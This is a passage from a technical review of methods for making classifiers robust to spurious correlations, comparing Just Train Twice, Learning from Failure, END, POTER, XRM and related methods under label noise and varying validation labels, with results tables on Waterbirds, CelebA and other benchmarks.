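A model that used only the background would correctly classify all the hidden birds on matching backgrounds. The reference model misclassifies hard majority examples when it has begun to use the core feature, or when the examples contain no other cue it could use, as in most of MultiNLI.

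Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured how much an object's size and background each contribute to difficulty. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them at three sizes, either onto their own background with the object painted out or onto a random one. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 46.6% of the largest objects in the centre of a random background, but only 38.6% of the smallest objects in the centre of their own background. The small objects on their own background were also harder than the large ones on a random background for most of the other networks they tested.

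Fatima and colleagues then trained on a mixture in which 80% of the images were easy, with medium-sized or large objects on their own backgrounds. Medium images had either the smallest objects on their own backgrounds or the largest objects on random backgrounds. Hard images had smaller objects on random backgrounds.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
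| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Just Train Twice did worse than standard training in every category, by 11 to 14 points. Fatima and colleagues think the repeated images made the task too difficult to learn. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a reference model can make errors for many reasons unrelated to the background. But the experiment doesn't separate images with small objects from those with mismatched backgrounds, so it can't show which of the repeated images hurt performance.

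The difficulty of the core features can also hide a spurious feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained networks to tell men from women in portraits where some of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Even when half of the men wore glasses, portraits with and without glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard, so collecting the mistakes would not have revealed the problem. The networks still learned to associate glasses with men, and accuracy on women with glasses fell.

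### Does extra weight on hard examples help anyway?

Kumar defends impure error sets by arguing that precision matters less than recall, because upweighting a majority example does little harm. In Kumar's Waterbirds experiment, which uses a different way of detecting minority images, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by only one or two points. But this argument is about majority images that the model already classifies correctly, whereas the majority images in Just Train Twice's error set are ones that the reference model got wrong.

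On Waterbirds, hard examples seem to be neither especially useful nor especially harmful. Liu and colleagues' swap tests the argument that hard examples deserve more attention whatever their group, because the model has the most left to learn from them. Replacing the selected images with ordinary members of the same groups lowered performance by only 0.7 points, and the drop should have been larger if the images' hardness had been what helped.

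Mulchandani and Kim found a reason to expect harm. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then tested the trained network on images of another class with the same line. The network learned to ignore the line when they drew it on the 100 easiest images, but when they drew it on the 100 hardest, the network misclassified almost every test image with the line, although only 0.2% of the training images contained it. The network can lower its loss without the line when the object is easy to recognise, but the line may be the quickest way to do so when the object is hard to recognise.

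By the same logic, repeating a barely visible waterbird on water could strengthen the link between water and waterbirds. Mulchandani and Kim therefore deleted the hardest majority examples instead of repeating them as Just Train Twice does. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, versus the 86.7% and 72.6% Liu and colleagues reported for Just Train Twice. The comparison somewhat favours deletion, because the deletion method used group labels for the training data on these datasets. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hard majority examples need more weight.

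Studies that keep only part of the training data have similar results. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored each example by how far a trained model's predicted probabilities were from the true label. High scores identified minority examples better than chance on all five datasets for which they plot the result. They then trained new models on either the hardest 40% of the data or a random 40%, balancing the classes as far as possible.

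| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, random 40% | Worst-group accuracy, hardest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% |

Selecting hard examples helped on Waterbirds and hurt on the other three datasets Liu and colleagues had used. Discarding the easy examples is harsher than giving them less weight, so this result probably overstates the harm Just Train Twice would do. In another test, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of images from each group and varied only their difficulty. On Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, choosing the hardest images in each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random did. They describe this as a caveat for methods that use difficulty to find minority examples.

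Weighting the mistakes more cleverly may not solve the problem. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), which introduced AFR, trains a small network on CelebA to weight each image using its true label and a standard model's predicted probabilities. The goal was to give all four groups the same total weight, but the network failed even though its training used the group labels. Presumably too many blond women and blond men get similar predictions for any such rule to tell them apart.

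Fazla and Hashemi train one model to be biased, then train a second with the biased model's log-probabilities added to its scores, much as Sanh and colleagues did. A high loss under the biased model suggests that an image has a mismatched background, while a high loss under the second model suggests a difficult bird. For the 100 images with the most difficult birds by this measure, the scores closely matched those from a model trained on the birds alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

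They then selected 10% of the training data, taking images with mismatched backgrounds first and using the bird scores to choose among the rest. The table compares this with choosing by a single difficulty score. The background is the spurious feature in MetaShift, a collection of photographs, and the only misleading cue in this version of UrbanCars.

| Training data, 10% of the total | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
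|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest by a single score | 88.1% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Selected with two scores | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, a single score works almost as well as two, so results on that dataset do little to show how much worse a single score does on the others. Both scores still depend on the biased model having learned the background rather than the object.

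## What happens when some labels are wrong?

When an image's label is wrong, a reference model's prediction usually differs from it, and a more accurate model's prediction differs more reliably. Error sets therefore contain mislabeled images as well as minority examples and hard ones.

Researchers who study label noise treat high-loss examples as probably mislabelled and give them less weight, while researchers who study spurious features treat them as the minority and give them more. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, call the two remedies "exact opposites". *Learning from Failure* uses both. Its reference model gives high-loss examples less weight through generalised cross-entropy, a loss first designed for noisy labels, and its second model gives them more.

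*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) finds minority examples with a tool built for finding wrong labels. The tool estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were left out of training. A network can predict a typical example from the rest of the data, but not one that contradicts the pattern it has learned. Mislabelled and minority examples both contradict that pattern, so the tool alone can't distinguish them.

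Cleaning the data first doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and Yun ran several standard noise-removal methods on a biased dataset with almost 5,000 wrong labels. Nearly all the methods removed almost every wrong label, but they also removed minority images. When Ahn and Yun gave the minority images 50 times the usual weight, the methods could remove the noise and keep those images. But assigning those weights in practice requires already knowing which images belong to the minority.

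### Flipping labels in Waterbirds

With correct labels, the imaginary reference model that uses only the background makes 240 mistakes, which are exactly the minority images. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, about 455 of the 4,555 majority images get a label that contradicts their background and enter the error set. About 24 of the 240 minority images get a label that agrees with their background and drop out. For example, the model's prediction for a waterbird in a forest counts as correct if the image is mislabelled "landbird".

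| Labels flipped | Majority images in error set, all mislabelled | Minority images in error set, all correctly labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 100% |
| 10% | 455 | 216 | 32% |
| 20% | 911 | 192 | 17% |
| 30% | 1,366 | 168 | 11% |

If m is the minority groups' share of the data and r is the share of labels flipped, then

precision = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r]

This equals one half when r = m. On Waterbirds, 5% wrong labels are enough to make half of the error set mislabelled. On the version of Colored MNIST where only 0.5% of images have an unusual colour, 0.5% wrong labels would be enough.

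Recall falls much more slowly, from 100% to 70% at 30% noise. The damage comes mainly from the mislabelled majority images and the weight they receive. With 10% of labels flipped, about 3,148 landbirds on land keep the right label and 350 become "waterbirds". If each mistake counts 19 times, which was the right factor for clean labels, the 350 count as much as 6,650 images. About two thirds of the weight on pictures of landbirds on land then favours the answer "waterbird". In general, the wrong answer outweighs the right one for majority images as soon as

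λ_up > (1 − r) / r

With the factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds, about 1% of wrong labels is enough.

A reference model that resists label noise doesn't keep mislabeled images out of the error set, as Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. The model's correct predictions still disagree with the wrong labels.

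### Results with randomly flipped labels

In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) randomly flipped labels in the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
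| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| CelebA | Standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |

With 20% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 13.5%, far worse than guessing between two kinds of bird. The final model must have learned to give the wrong answer systematically, as the weights above suggest it would. Accuracy collapsed later than the formula predicts, perhaps because a network can memorise a repeated image without applying its label to similar ones. On CelebA with 20% noise, accuracy varied by 36 points between runs, so probably only some runs collapsed.

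Oh and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' set-up, which was tuned for the original labels. Someone who retuned the method on clean validation data with group labels could always choose λ_up = 1, which is standard training. The high-noise figures therefore show how the method performs without retuning for the noise, rather than its best possible performance.

Learning from Failure is harder to interpret because it collapsed on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. The most likely reason is that it had little effect on Waterbirds even without added noise. It beat standard training by only 2.3 points there, compared with 30 points on CelebA. Weights that hardly change the model can't do much harm when they are assigned to the wrong images. Ahn and Yun's results fit this explanation. On Colored MNIST, where Learning from Failure normally helps a great deal, it fell below standard training as they added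 noise.

Class imbalance may also contribute. Only 15% of the portraits in CelebA show blond people, so flipping 10% of all labels produces about 13,850 false "blond" labels and leaves 21,840 true ones. About 39% of the "blond" labels are then wrong, compared with 27% of the "waterbird" labels in Waterbirds. Neither experiment separates this effect from the other.

The problem also occurs with text. In *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped labels in MultiNLI and found that Just Train Twice did poorly even at a low noise rate.

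Human group labels don't prevent it either. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9% with 10% label noise and to 52.2% with 30%. Groups depend on the label, so wrong labels put images in the wrong groups. After 10% of the labels are flipped, the "waterbirds on land" group contains about 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabelled landbirds. Perfect background labels would not separate them, because all of these images have land backgrounds.

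### Choosing examples by uncertainty

Oh and colleagues' own method, END, selects examples without looking at their labels. It measures how uncertain the reference model is, using the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c, summing over the classes c

Suppose the reference model gives a landbird on land a 95% probability of being a landbird. The loss is 0.05 if the label is right and 3.0 if it is wrong, but the entropy is 0.20 either way. An image on which the model is split evenly has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible with two classes. END works as follows:

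1. Train a reference model with the loss 2(1 − p), which is twice the generalised cross-entropy at q = 1. This discourages the model from memorising wrong labels.
2. Add a penalty for overconfident predictions, and average the predictions of several snapshots of the model.
3. Select the training examples with unusually high entropy.
4. Add extra copies of them to the training set and train the final model in the standard way.

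Flipping 30% of labels lowered END's worst-group accuracy from 82.8% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 82.6% to 77.8% on CelebA. Without added noise, END was slightly worse than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and about equal on CelebA. Standard training with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that resists noise, reached only 66.0% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, so such a loss was not enough by itself.

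Unlike Just Train Twice, END assumes that the reference model is unsure about minority examples. The imaginary background-only model fails this requirement because it gives every image with the same background the same probabilities, so it can't be less sure about a landbird on water than about a waterbird on water. Since 98% of land images show landbirds but only 85% of water images show waterbirds, its uncertain images would be all the water images. Only 15% of those belong to a minority group, and the selection would miss every waterbird on land. END needs a reference model that also uses the bird, so that the bird and the background favor different labels in minority examples.

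Oh and colleagues prove that selecting examples by uncertainty works in a setting where this is true. The inputs have many two-valued features that are independent within each class, and a linear model uses all of them. The model is then most uncertain mostly on examples whose predictive features point to the wrong class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the whole dataset, but they are more common among examples with a high loss. In practice, the selection also picks up many other examples. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, only about 30% of the selected images at most came from the minority groups, though this is still six times their share of the data.

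Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB, also uses entropy, but it trains its reference model only on low-loss examples, which are mostly majority images with correct labels. It then samples training images in proportion to their entropy and trains the final model on them with generalised cross-entropy, which limits the effect of wrong labels. On a Colored MNIST training set with 1% unusual colours and 10% wrong labels, DENEB reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for standard training.

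### Allowing only simple groups

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) still concentrates on examples with a high loss, but restricts which sets of examples can count as a group. It trains an image classifier against an adversary, a second network that gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and is trained to put more weight on images where the classifier's loss is high. These weights have to be a simple function of the image's features and its label, whereas CVaR DRO, described earlier, in effect lets the adversary pick any images.

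A sufficiently restricted adversary shouldn't be able to single out 480 unrelated images with flipped labels, because they don't fit a simple rule like "labelled waterbird, on land". The method assumes that the groups that matter differ in something simple, such as background or lighting, and that mislabelled images have no such feature in common.

With random noise added to Waterbirds and CelebA, the method did much better on the worst group than Just Train Twice and CVaR DRO. Without added noise, it did about as well as Just Train Twice, scoring 86.3% on Waterbirds compared with 86.6%.

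However, the restriction gives less protection than the argument suggests. With 10% noise, the simple rule "labelled waterbird, on land" selects the same 350 mislabelled landbirds and 50 real waterbirds that cause problems for group DRO. To do better, the weights must also depend on the bird. But an adversary that can recognise landbirds and has access to the labels can also pick out the landbirds wrongly labelled "waterbird". *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges part of this danger, noting that the classifier will end up memorising the mislabelled examples if the adversary can still separate them.

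### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before looking for a model's mistakes. For each image, they find the k images whose representations in a trained network are closest to its own, and replace its label with the most common label among those neighbours. If an image has 15 neighbours that all show the same kind of bird, and 20% of labels are wrong at random, the vote gives the wrong answer about 0.4% of the time. After one round of voting, they collect a reference model's mistakes as usual and retrain the network's last layer with more weight on the images that model got wrong.

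This assumes that images of the same class lie close together in the network's representation, which is more plausible if the network learned from clean labels. Stromberg and colleagues used such a network. When 30% of the labels in the retraining data were flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% with the vote and 19.5% without it. Part of that accuracy came from the clean network. Weighting examples by group, without correcting any labels, reached 84.8% in the same tests, although it required background labels.

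*Optimal Transport Reweighting* repeated the test with label noise throughout training, so the network itself learned from wrong labels. Label spreading then reached only 68.9% at 30% noise. The table compares the methods' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The figures for END and for label spreading with a clean network come from the papers that introduced them, so small differences mean little.

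| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Label spreading, clean network | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Label spreading, noisy network | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

### Reweighting towards a clean set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting* proposes POTER, the method in the last row. POTER takes validation images with group labels as a reference set and weights each training image by how well it matches reference images with the same label, without using a model's mistakes. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" is a poor match for real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

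Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a clean set more directly. They first train a network on most of the training data and hold out the rest, for example a tenth. Then they retrain the last layer on the held-out images while adjusting the weight of each one. For every held-out image, they estimate how a little more weight would change the loss on a small set with correct labels and known groups:

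influence = −(gradient of the clean set's loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the image's loss)

H describes how the weighted training loss curves around the current solution, which determines how far the last layer would move. If an image's influence is negative, giving it more weight would reduce the loss on the clean set, so the method raises its weight. The method emphasizes the groups in the clean set that currently have the highest loss.

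Training on a mislabelled image moves the model away from what the clean set requires, no matter how high the image's loss is. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all mislabelled minority images got a weight close to zero. But they added noise only to the held-out labels, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when the network itself has learned from wrong labels.

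Both methods need a small set of images with known groups and trustworthy labels, which removes much of the original appeal of using a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice usually needs such a set only to choose its settings, whereas these methods use it to determine the weights.

The reference set need not be perfect. POTER still reached 82.5% on Waterbirds with 30% of the reference labels flipped, even though about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" then showed landbirds. It also reached 89.3% when it used the whole validation set without any group labels. In that validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on each background, so this result depends on someone having balanced the data beforehand.

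### Noise concentrated in one group

Flipping labels at random distributes the errors evenly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* also flips labels only in the minority groups, which hurts label spreading much more.

| Minority labels flipped | Label spreading, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | Label spreading, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
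| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, flipping 60% of the minority labels affects only 144 images, or 3% of the training set. But if 60% of an image's neighbours have the wrong label, a vote among 15 of them is wrong about 79% of the time. The vote then spreads the errors to correctly labelled images.

Just Train Twice was not part of this test. Judging by the arithmetic, this noise would probably harm its error set less than random noise would, because every flipped minority image now has a label that agrees with its background. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, the background-only model would make 96 mistakes, all on correctly labelled minority images. If the noise were instead only among landbirds on land, a 10% rate would add 350 mislabelled images to the 240 minority images in the error set. The effect of noise therefore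 depends on whether the wrong labels contradict the spurious feature, as well as on how many there are. Noise can even help, as it did for EIIL on Colored MNIST by keeping the reference model from relying on shape.

END would probably have the opposite problem. It ignores labels when it selects images, so it would copy minority images whether or not their labels were correct. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, most of the extra copies would train the final model to rely on the background.

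*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* is vulnerable to label errors that follow a simple pattern. If an annotator had labelled every gull "landbird", the gulls on water would have a high loss and would be easy to describe, so the adversary could treat them as a neglected group.

Once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, the training data favour the wrong answer for that group. If most waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", a model fits those labels better by classifying the birds as landbirds than as waterbirds. Only information from elsewhere can correct this, which is why POTER's clean reference set helps so much here.

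Errors in real datasets are more likely to follow patterns like these, as they do in the original Waterbirds, than to be random. But most of the tests, including those from 2025 and 2026, flip labels artificially. Oh and colleagues instead use two collections of laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. The measurements are noisy because laboratories work under different conditions, and a model can use the drug alone or the protein alone as a shortcut.

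The task is to predict a number, so Just Train Twice doesn't apply directly, and the comparison instead used a version that repeats the examples with the largest errors. On Davis, one of the datasets, repeating these examples raised the squared error on the worst group from 0.86 to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79. Results for standard training varied by 0.14 between runs, so END's improvement could be chance. The harm from repeating the largest errors is somewhat clearer, though results for that method varied more, by 0.24.

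## Who decides that the reference model is biased in the right way?

Even with perfect labels, the error set depends on how long the reference model has trained. At the start, a network might call every Waterbirds image a landbird, because landbirds are more common. It would then misclassify all 1,113 waterbirds, of which only 56, or 5%, belong to a minority group, which is no better than picking images at random. A network that used only the background would make 240 mistakes, all on minority images, and one that had fitted every training image would make none.

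The useful stage lies between the first and the last of these, and it can be short. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got better results with a reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs than with one trained for 20 or 100. Creager and colleagues also found that partly trained reference models worked better for EIIL on that dataset than fully trained ones. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) report in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that earlier methods of this kind reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the first model stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% without early stopping.

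The training loss doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps falling as the network learns the background, then the bird, and then memorises the exceptions. Someone has to choose the stopping point by other means.

### Choosing the settings

In practice, researchers use group labels to choose the reference model, as Liu and colleagues did in their main comparison. They also chose the settings for three methods by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

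| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

How settings are chosen matters more here than the method. On Waterbirds, it changes Just Train Twice's result by 24 points, whereas Just Train Twice beats standard training by 14 points when both have group labels. On CelebA, the two differences are about 41 and 34 points.

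Liu and colleagues explain that choosing by average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and more epochs. Both help a network fit the minority images individually, which leaves fewer of them in the error set. But the search also covered the second model's settings, so a worse reference model doesn't explain the whole drop. A second model that memorises its repeated images will also do badly on new ones.

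### What this does to the definition

An earlier section defined a feature as spurious if a reference model relies on it, given the data, architecture, loss and training length. But the people who choose the training length have already identified the spurious feature. They label the background of each validation image, try many reference models, and keep the one that most improves accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They would tend to reject a reference model that had learned something other than the background.

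Even with the same images and candidate models, the choice of validation labels could change which feature the method treats as spurious. On Li and colleagues' UrbanCars dataset, Just Train Twice reduced the harm from unusual backgrounds when the reference model was trained for one epoch, and the harm from unusual objects when it was trained for two. Someone choosing between these models would therefore probably pick one epoch if their validation labels covered the background, and two if they covered the object.

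Liu and colleagues acknowledge that validation labels let the method "identify error sets that improve accuracy on groups we care about". In their closing discussion, they say that users must be aware of the spurious correlation to define the groups, and they leave open how well the method works if users define the wrong ones.

This could be seen as a strength, because the original definition left out what the designers want and the validation labels add it. The reference model then only extends a judgement that people have made about a few hundred images to thousands of others, which is useful but doesn't discover an unknown spurious feature.

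Descriptions of the methods often obscure the difference. *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice's 86.7% on Waterbirds among results that use no group labels for training or validation, although Liu and colleagues used validation group labels to choose the settings. *SAGE* correctly lists Learning from Failure's Waterbirds score under methods that use group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method in its comparison used group labels to select the final model, including methods designed to work without them.

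### How few labels are enough?

One could reply that a small validation set takes little effort to build. Liu and colleagues tested this by choosing the settings for Just Train Twice using only part of the validation data.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

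A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, worked as well as the full set. At a twentieth, accuracy fell by almost 11 points. (The caption to these results attributes the drop to CelebA, but the drop is in the Waterbirds numbers.) A twentieth of the set contains about seven waterbirds on land, so a single image changes that group's validation accuracy by 14 points. A twentieth of CelebA's validation set is 993 portraits, but probably only about nine of them show blond men, so the good result there may be partly luck.

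The Waterbirds result is also less encouraging than it looks, because the validation set has half of each kind of bird on each background. With the training set's proportions, its 1,199 images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and a tenth of those images would include one or two. A user who set aside some of the training data would need a much larger sample to measure the same thing.

Delzer and Bender tested that situation in their 2026 reproducibility study. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each minority group, so a model's measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They chose models by average accuracy across the groups and found the choice unreliable. In some cases, correction with partly wrong group labels gave better test results than correction with the true ones. They didn't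 test Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure, but both methods usually depend on the same kind of measurement.

A different objection, from Pezeshki and colleagues, is that needing group labels for tuning defeats the purpose of inferring groups. Anyone who has a small set of images with group labels can instead use it to retrain the last layer of a standard network, as DFR does, and DFR does better than Just Train Twice, which infers groups from a model's mistakes.

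### Several biased models instead of one

If the stopping point matters so much because the reference model gradually learns from minority examples, one could remove those examples from its training data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, first checked that this would help if someone knew which examples to remove. They used Learning from Failure, with ordinary cross-entropy for the reference model, on data with 1% minority examples. On Colored MNIST, removing 80% of the minority examples from the reference model's data raised the second model's accuracy from 58.5% to 81.6%. Also removing 80% of the majority examples lowered it to 63.2%, because the reference model also needs many examples to learn the bias.

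Their method, BiasEnsemble, finds the examples to remove by a vote:

1. Train five networks from different random starting points for 1,000 steps each, using generalised cross-entropy. The main training later takes 50,000 steps.
2. Let each network mark every example whose correct label it gives a probability below 0.99.
3. Remove the examples that at least three of the five networks have marked.
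4. Train the reference model on the remaining examples, and the second model on all of them, with weights computed as in Learning from Failure.

The method uses five networks because a bias such as gender consists of several visible details. In portraits, one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair, so a single network could misjudge an image that lacked the detail it relied on.

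The next table shows how much of the data remained after the vote and the second model's accuracy on test images without the spurious correlation. The portraits are labelled by age, with gender as the spurious feature. Nam and colleagues collected the photographs of actions.

| Dataset, 1% minority | Minority examples left | Majority examples left | Learning from Failure | With BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
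| Colored MNIST | 1.4% | almost 100% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| Portraits | 24.4% | 92.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs and cats | 9.5% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Actions | 51.4% | 98.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

BiasEnsemble improved accuracy on all four datasets with the same settings, and it worked with probability thresholds from 0.9 to 0.999. It also helped when minority examples were less rare. When they made up 5% of the portraits, Learning from Failure reached 79.8% accuracy, below the 82.9% of standard training, but adding BiasEnsemble raised it to 85.5%.

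The extra networks did not always help in the expected way. On the portraits, five networks left about as many minority examples in the data as one network did (24.4% against 24.5%), but they threw away fewer majority examples.

Lee and colleagues report the best accuracy each model reached on the unbiased test set at any point in training. The comparison is fair because they did this for every method, but someone with only biased data could not have identified that point. The vote also can't show that the shared bias is unwanted. If the task had been to predict gender from portraits in which age was misleading, five briefly trained networks might well have agreed on gender. BiasEnsemble would then have produced a reference model that relied even more exclusively on gender, the core feature.

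### XRM

Pezeshki and colleagues set out to remove the need for group labels completely, including for tuning. Their method, cross-risk minimisation or XRM, addresses two problems with using a network's mistakes on its own training data. The network may have memorised some minority examples, and it may have learned the core feature well enough to classify others. XRM deals with the first by having two networks, called twins, judge each other's data, and with the second by changing labels during training:

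1. Assign each training example at random to one of the twins, which trains on it. The other twin never does.
2. At every step, have the other twin predict the example's label.
3. If that prediction contradicts the current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with the other twin's confidence.
4. Repeat the training with different settings, and keep the pair of twins for which the largest number of labels differ from the originals at the end.
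5. Put an example in one environment if both twins predict its original label, and in the other if either twin gets it wrong. Do the same for the validation data.
6. Train a final model on the inferred groups, for example with group DRO, and use the inferred validation groups to tune it.

If n is the number of classes and p is the probability that the other twin gives to its prediction, then

probability of replacing the label = (p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1)

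With two classes, this is 2p − 1. Suppose the first twin trains on an image of a landbird on water. If the second twin is 95% sure that the bird is a waterbird, the label changes to "waterbird" with probability 0.9. If it is only 55% sure, the probability is 0.1. Once the label changes, the first twin learns from this image to associate water with waterbirds. It then makes the same mistake more confidently on the second twin's images, and so on. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. The labels gradually come to describe the background instead of the bird, so further training no longer teaches the twins about birds.

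The count of changed labels replaces the labelled validation set. On Waterbirds, twins that used only the background would produce 240 changed labels, and twins that recognised every bird would produce none. When Pezeshki and colleagues compared settings on this dataset, twins with more changed labels led to clearly better worst-group accuracy.

The number of changed labels can still reveal whether the twins rely on the background when some labels are randomly wrong. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped, twins that recognised every bird would change about 480 labels, while twins that used only the background would change about 671. But the mislabelled images would still end up in the wrong groups.

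The table gives the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with three kinds of groups: the classes alone, groups that people defined, and groups from XRM.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
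| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM's groups were on average about as good as human-annotated ones (80.4% against 80.5%). They were far better on Colored MNIST, where group DRO gains little from the given environments because colour predicts the label well in both.

XRM's groups don't suit every second stage. On CivilComments, discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 44.6%, while doing the same with only the classes gave 65.4%.

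Pezeshki and colleagues describe Just Train Twice as the second-best method without any group labels, but its average of 58.9% on the first four datasets is below the 63.9% they measured for standard training. Their results also include BAM, another method that starts from a deliberately biased model, at 79.8%. XRM therefore leads BAM, the best alternative, by less than a point, but their results together make it more credible that a biased model can be useful without group labels.

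### What XRM still assumes

XRM has no labelled validation set and treats every confident mistake as a sign that its twin models rely on a spurious feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested how far this assumption holds on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the test sets, the spurious feature predicts the correct label only 10% of the time.

| Core feature | Core right | Spurious right in training | Standard training | XRM with group DRO |
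|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM did well whenever colour was spurious and badly whenever colour was core. In the second row, XRM still removed colour although shape is the better predictor, so the twins evidently followed the easier feature even when it was less reliable. The training data have the same distribution in the second and third rows, and in the first and fourth. XRM can't distinguish between the rows within each pair, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

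The counting rule doesn't resolve this either. In the first version, twins that relied only on colour would eventually change about 15% of the labels, and twins that relied only on shape would change about 25%. The rule would therefore select the wrong twins, the ones that relied on shape. XRM presumably succeeded because no setting produced twins that ignored colour. The networks' tendency to rely on easy features protects XRM from this error, and the count only selects among models that already share that tendency.

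Someone must therefore still decide whether to use XRM or standard training. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems where the user wants the model to ignore the feature it learns fastest. Users make this judgement about the task in place of the one they used to express through group labels. They need to know much less, because they don't have to identify that feature, but they can more easily make a mistake without noticing, because they have no labelled images that would reveal it.

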